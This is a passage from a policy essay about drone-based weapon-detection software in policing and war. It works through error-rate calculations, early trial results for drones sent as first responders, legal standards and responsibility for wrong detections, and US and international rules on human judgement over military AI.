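Taylor's figure of 6% is also the best argument for police drones, because officers who had heard, correctly, that the person had a phone made far fewer mistakes than officers who had heard nothing. Axios' *CMPD will use drones as first responders* (2025) quotes the police chief of Charlotte, North Carolina, who wants drones for this reason. If a caller reports a gun, the drone may show that the person is holding a phone.

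A rough calculation shows how accurate such reports would have to be. Suppose a drone operator reports either "gun" or "phone" for each man who is really holding a phone, and officers respond as they did in the simulator. If a share *e* of these reports wrongly say "gun", then

Mistaken shootings = 62% × *e* + 6% × (1 − *e*)

This rate is lower than the 28% for officers who heard nothing, as long as fewer than about 39% of reports are wrong. If 5% were wrong, it would be about 9%.

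The result is different for a system that reports only guns and otherwise stays silent. When it is silent, the rate of mistaken shootings would stay at 28%, so with 5% false alarms the overall rate would be 62% × 0.05 + 28% × 0.95, or about 30%. In this model, alarms alone can only increase mistaken shootings, because the reduction comes from telling officers that the object is harmless. ZeroEyes advertises a drone-based product that sends alerts when it detects something. Officers who know that a drone is watching might take its silence as a sign that the object is harmless, which would lower the rate but leave them less prepared for a gun that the software had missed.

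The percentages come from a scene in which a man suddenly thrusts an object at an officer, so they don't apply to ordinary encounters. But they suggest that police should ask an operator to report harmless objects as carefully as weapons.

In Fairfax County, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping centre. A drone arrived in 57 seconds, and its video showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars. Officers then lowered the priority of their response, according to the police chief's account reported by WTOP. A single case chosen by the chief can't show how often drones calm a situation or escalate it.

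The best measurements so far are of speed. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, completed the first randomised trial of a programme using drones as first responders, with the police of Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives the results for 652 drone flights between December 2025 and April 2026. The median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrols. When police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.

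In 19.5% of the flights, or about 127, the drone's pilot decided that no officer needed to come. A former officer from Pearland, Texas, quoted in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, puts the share there at 24% to 25%. Sending no officer removes the risk that one will shoot the suspect by mistake. But it also means relying on the pilot's judgment from the air that nobody needs help, and neither source gives the number of calls in which somebody did.

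The trial's published results don't cover the use of force. A second study by Mourtgos's team, with a large urban police department, is meant to examine it. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) registers a trial in San Francisco whose main outcomes are waiting times, response times and how calls end. It is plausible that drones reduce police violence, but no one has yet published a measurement of the effect.

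A person watching plain video also provides these benefits, so they are not evidence for adding software that marks weapons. That software would have to improve on what the operator already sees.

### What differs from war

Armed people are much rarer in most towns than on a battlefield, and almost everyone on camera has nothing to do with the call police are answering. Police who scanned whole crowds for weapons would therefore get far more false alarms than if they checked only the person the caller had described.

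Police should also respond to an alarm differently from soldiers. Soldiers may be allowed to attack an enemy fighter on sight, while police have to limit force to what the situation requires, under legal standards that vary by country. After an alarm, officers should slow down, keep their distance, take cover and look again. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) reports that Taylor also recommends tactics that give officers more time. Police can usually take that time, because a man standing alone in a car park with an unknown object will often still be there in five minutes. They can't if he is walking into a school, and an officer who always doubted the warning would sometimes arrive too late.

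Police can also find out afterwards whether a warning was right, because they normally search or speak to the person and still have the video. Chesterfield County plans to publish its drone video within seven days, and Montgomery County publishes its drones' flight paths. A police force that used recognition software could measure the software's precision on its own streets by comparing every alarm with what its officers found. A Ukrainian drone unit can rarely do this.

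Video alone would not be enough, because it doesn't record what the officers had heard before they arrived. Investigators could reconstruct the Kenwood case because they knew when the alert, the cancellation and the principal's call came. A police force would need to keep the same information for each drone flight, along with the label, the score and the words sent over the radio. It would still learn little about missed threats, since officers seldom search people nobody has reported.

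CJTTEC suggests that agencies also compare the use of force on calls with and without a drone. A simple comparison could mislead, because police tend to send drones to the most dangerous calls, where officers use force more often anyway. Randomly choosing which qualifying calls get a drone would avoid this problem.

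## Responsibility and rules when a detection is wrong

When a warning proves false, investigators have to decide whether the person who acted on it had good enough reason to believe it. Soldiers and police officers are held to different standards, but neither allows them to rely only on a label on a screen.

### What the law of war requires

Soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who carries a rifle to guard animals is still protected. The main treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. When in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, in its law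 of war manual, to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. A headquarters planning tomorrow's strike therefore has to check more than a squad under fire does. Britain also declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the assessment, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

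The law judges attackers by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained, so an attack based on a false alarm isn't automatically unlawful. Commanders can also breach the duty to verify targets by trusting a machine too little. A commander who could have used a drone to check a courtyard for children, but didn't because he distrusted its software, may not have done everything feasible to verify the target.

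### Thirty seconds and a score of 80%

Suppose a drone's software labels a man "armed person" with a confidence score of 80%. A mortar crew is ready to fire, and the man will disappear behind a house in 30 seconds.

If the score is calibrated for this place, there is an 80% chance that he has a weapon. The chance that he is a lawful target is lower:

Probability of a lawful target = probability that he is armed × share of armed people there who are fighters

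If half of the armed people in the area are fighters, the result is 40%. If nine in ten are, it is 72%. Under the earlier threshold rule, if shooting a harmless person is ten times as bad as leaving a gunman alone, firing requires a probability above 91%. Even if the operator were certain the person had a rifle, the probability in the second case would be only 90%. The law sets no such number, and the ratio of ten is invented, but the calculation shows how much the operator still has to find out before firing.

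| Still to check | How | Possible in 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a weapon? | Zoom in, or replay the last ten seconds | Usually |
| Is he a friendly soldier or a policeman? | Call nearby units | Only if they answer at once |
| Is he taking part in the fighting? | Watch what he does | Often not |
| Who is near him? | Widen the view | Partly, since roofs and walls hide people |
| Is the picture current? | Check the delay on the video | Yes |

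The fourth question matters even if the man is a fighter, because a mortar shell can also kill people in the next house. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The reason for the time limit also matters. If the man is about to walk out of view, the unit may lose an opportunity by waiting, but nobody is in immediate danger. The squad can take cover and the drone can follow him, so the operator should hold fire while the doubt remains. If he is aiming at the squad, his behaviour is strong evidence that he is taking part in the fighting, and the soldiers may defend themselves. If headquarters allows 30 seconds per target to keep up its rate of strikes, it could hardly argue afterwards that further checks were not feasible, because it could have allowed time for them.

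### When a police officer's belief is reasonable

Police officers may use force only if it is reasonable. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges must ask what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done, without the benefit of hindsight. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the court added that judges must consider everything relevant that led up to the shooting, not only the moment of danger. That can include what dispatch told the officer and what the officer did to check it.

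Under English law, a criminal court asks whether an officer who used force honestly believed there was a threat, and whether the force was reasonable if the facts were as the officer believed. In a civil claim, a mistaken belief must also have been reasonable.

A machine's false alarm can help make an officer's belief reasonable, but how much should depend on the machine's record. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man at a bus stop had a gun. The Supreme Court ruled that police could not stop and search him on that basis alone, because they had no sign that the caller was reliable. The case was about a search, not a shooting, and software differs from an anonymous caller because police can measure how often its alarms are right. If fewer than 1% of alerts need a police response, as in Baltimore County's schools, an officer who knows this has little reason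 to believe from an alert alone that someone has a gun, but an officer who hears only "man with gun" over the radio can't make that judgement.

The officer also has to keep looking. If she arrives and sees a packet of crisps in the man's hand, the alarm no longer gives her a reason to think he is armed.

An institution can be at fault even when the officer's belief is reasonable. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, after their superiors wrongly told them that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had good reason to believe this, but ruled by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation. The same reasoning could apply to a police force that sends officers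 to a false alarm without telling them how uncertain the alarm was.

### Who should answer for the mistake

The person who approved the action is the obvious candidate for responsibility, since that person could have refused. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes taking this view of his own mistake. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. People would have less reason to check before approving an action if they bore no responsibility for it.

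Blaming the last person in the chain can protect everyone else from blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator has little power to refuse if they have 15 seconds per report, can't see the error rate and have a commander who complains about delays. The operator may not be criminally liable, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and someone who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter doesn't intend to attack a civilian.

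Commanders and institutions have more power over the error rate than operators do. They choose the alarm threshold, the training, the staffing and the time allowed for each decision, and one bad setting can affect thousands of decisions, as the Patriot's classification criteria showed. They can also test these choices before anyone is in danger. This is a strong reason to hold them responsible for recurring errors.

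It is difficult to hold any individual legally liable for a wrong detection. A commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but if the operator made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime to prevent. Institutions can also divide responsibility for a failure among so many offices that no individual faces consequences. The Pentagon punished nobody after the Kabul strike. A state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, but generally only if it broke the law, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful.

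The maker may know best where its software fails, because it chose the training images and ran the first tests. If it advertises how many vehicles its detector finds but does not disclose false alarms, the buyer cannot set a sensible threshold. Makers usually argue that the army chose where to use the product, and US law gives this defence some force. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. The last condition encourages suppliers to disclose known dangers, but it may also discourage them from looking thoroughly for others.

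Suppliers may also have less say over how the military uses their products. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. If a supplier disclosed that its detector was untested in a certain landscape but could not forbid its use there, the supplier has a better case for blaming the user.

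Some philosophers argue that nobody may be fully answerable for a machine's mistake. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. With a drone that only advises, a harmless person could die even though the maker met its contract, the commander chose a tested threshold and the operator followed the training. None of them would have intended the death or been able to predict that particular error.

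In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects armed forces to close these gaps in responsibility with rules, as they already do when ships run aground or planes crash. They could name an officer who must approve the detection threshold for each region and answer for the results. That would settle who has to explain an error, but it wouldn't make a blameless person guilty, and some deaths in war were no one's fault even before detection software existed.

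For a drone that only advises, the responsibility gap is probably smaller than the philosophers' cases suggest, because a person always chose to act. Investigators can ask who could have discovered the error and how hard that would have been. If the video plainly showed a spade, the operator could have seen it. If the software repeatedly mislabeled spades as rifles across the province, the institution should have noticed, unless the maker had known and said nothing. Investigators can't tell these cases apart without a record of the label, the score, the threshold and the time the operator had.

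False all-clears raise the same questions, but the victims are often the army's own soldiers. Under a doctrine dating from *Feres v. United States* (1950), US soldiers generally cannot sue the government over injuries suffered in service. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court allowed some claims over inadequate equipment in Iraq to proceed. A soldier hurt after a false all-clear may therefore depend on a military inquiry to find out whether the commander knew how much the detector missed.

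### Whether human approval ensures control

Officials often respond to concerns about wrong detections by promising that a person will approve every attack. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that this may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI. The drone game is consistent with this warning, since participants had the final decision but mostly deferred to the robot.

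Suppose software raises 100 alarms, of which 60 are true and 40 false. The operator rejects four of the false ones and one of the true ones. A person has then approved every attack, but 36 of the 95 approved targets are wrong, so the share of mistakes has fallen only from 40% to 38%.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, asks Congress to require that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is a better test than whether a person is present, but it would need numerical limits to be enforceable. Checking an AI tool can also, at first, use up the time the tool was meant to save, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University. Just Security adds that operators may struggle to notice unreliable output because they can't see how the system produced it, so more time alone might not help.

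Kahn argues that a human in the loop can create a "false sense of security" and sometimes makes matters worse. Her example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for take-off, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual says the pilot, who remains responsible, "should attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

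The same argument supports accurate detectors. If soldiers mistake 8% of harmless people for gunmen and the software mistakes 4%, then rejecting the software endangers 40 more of every 1,000 harmless people the soldiers judge. Rejecting accurate warnings can also kill soldiers, and anyone who insists on human judgement has to count these deaths too.

But the comparison between human and machine error rates is valid only if both were measured in the conditions in which the unit will use the software. Engineers can test a carrier launch thoroughly because it follows nearly the same steps every time, while a detector may soon be used in a landscape that is new to it. Both rates must also count errors in judging whether a man is an enemy, not just whether he is armed.

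Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. The downing of Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns suggest that avoiding mistakes is harder than he allows, even in the air. He also thinks that software flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. Such software would make soldiers hesitate before firing, which is safer than reassuring them.

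### American rules

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who helped produce the 2023 version at the Pentagon, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America, but a remark in an interview doesn't change the directive.

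The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons. It also requires realistic testing, training for operators and commanders, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements address many of the problems with detectors, but they apply to weapon systems, not to detectors on their own. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for allowing waivers and for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

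In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the department on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear from public reports whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

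For surveillance drones, other parts of the memorandum may matter more. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt, including software that only advises, is reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, where many detectors fail. It also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations within 120 days.

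The memorandum's clause holding commanders accountable at every level concerns censorship, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and doesn't mention misidentified targets. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue, so a villager whose house the Americans shelled after a false alarm could not use it to claim compensation.

Rules on testing also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

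Critics want Congress to write firmer rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive leaves "human judgment" undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, with an exception for missile defence. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI.

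That second requirement could apply to a surveillance drone, because its detection might lead to an AI-generated target. The requirement's value would depend on whether the second source is independent. An analyst who looks at the same blurred picture, with the software's box already drawn around the man, doesn't use AI but could easily repeat the software's mistake.

### International texts

Other Western rules are similarly broad. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Wording like "appropriate" allows a decision to fire to be treated differently from a decision to take cover, but it doesn't specify how long an operator should spend examining an image.

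The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more specific about trust. It calls for people who use military AI or approve its use to be trained well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, including drones that only advise, but it isn't legally binding. It has no clause on algorithm aversion, so a course that taught soldiers to doubt every alarm might appear to satisfy it while making them ignore good warnings.

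Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of states that support binding rules, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

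Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. Early in the week, most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia still rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from countries including the United States and Russia.

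Kahn notes that the experts' draft mentions automation bias. But even a binding version might do little about surveillance drones, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

The American and Chinese presidents also discussed military AI in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. His version did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither account specifies what the human has to check, so an operator who approves every detection after one second would still count as "involved".

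### Which rules reach a drone that only advises

| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach an unarmed drone that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Yes, through the people who plan or decide on an attack |
| Law on police force | Binding, varies by country | Yes, through the officer and sometimes the police force |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | No |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binding on US agencies, creates no right to sue | Yes, on testing and training |
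| July 2026 bill on AI-generated targets | A proposal | Probably, if its detection leads to a target |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Probably not |
| US and Chinese statements | Political statements | Perhaps, but they set no test |

The directive can cover detection software in one drone but not in another, even when a false alarm would put a person in the same danger. If an autonomous armed drone finds a man and attacks him, its software falls under the directive's testing rules. But if an unarmed drone uses the same software to mark him and a soldier then calls for unguided mortar fire, neither the drone nor the shell falls under the directive.

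*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons should cover targeting software as well as the weapons it commands. But the paper's proposed definition includes only software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a program that marks a person and waits for a soldier's approval. To close this gap, the Pentagon could apply the directive's testing and training requirements to any software whose detections soldiers use to choose targets, whether or not the drone carries a weapon.
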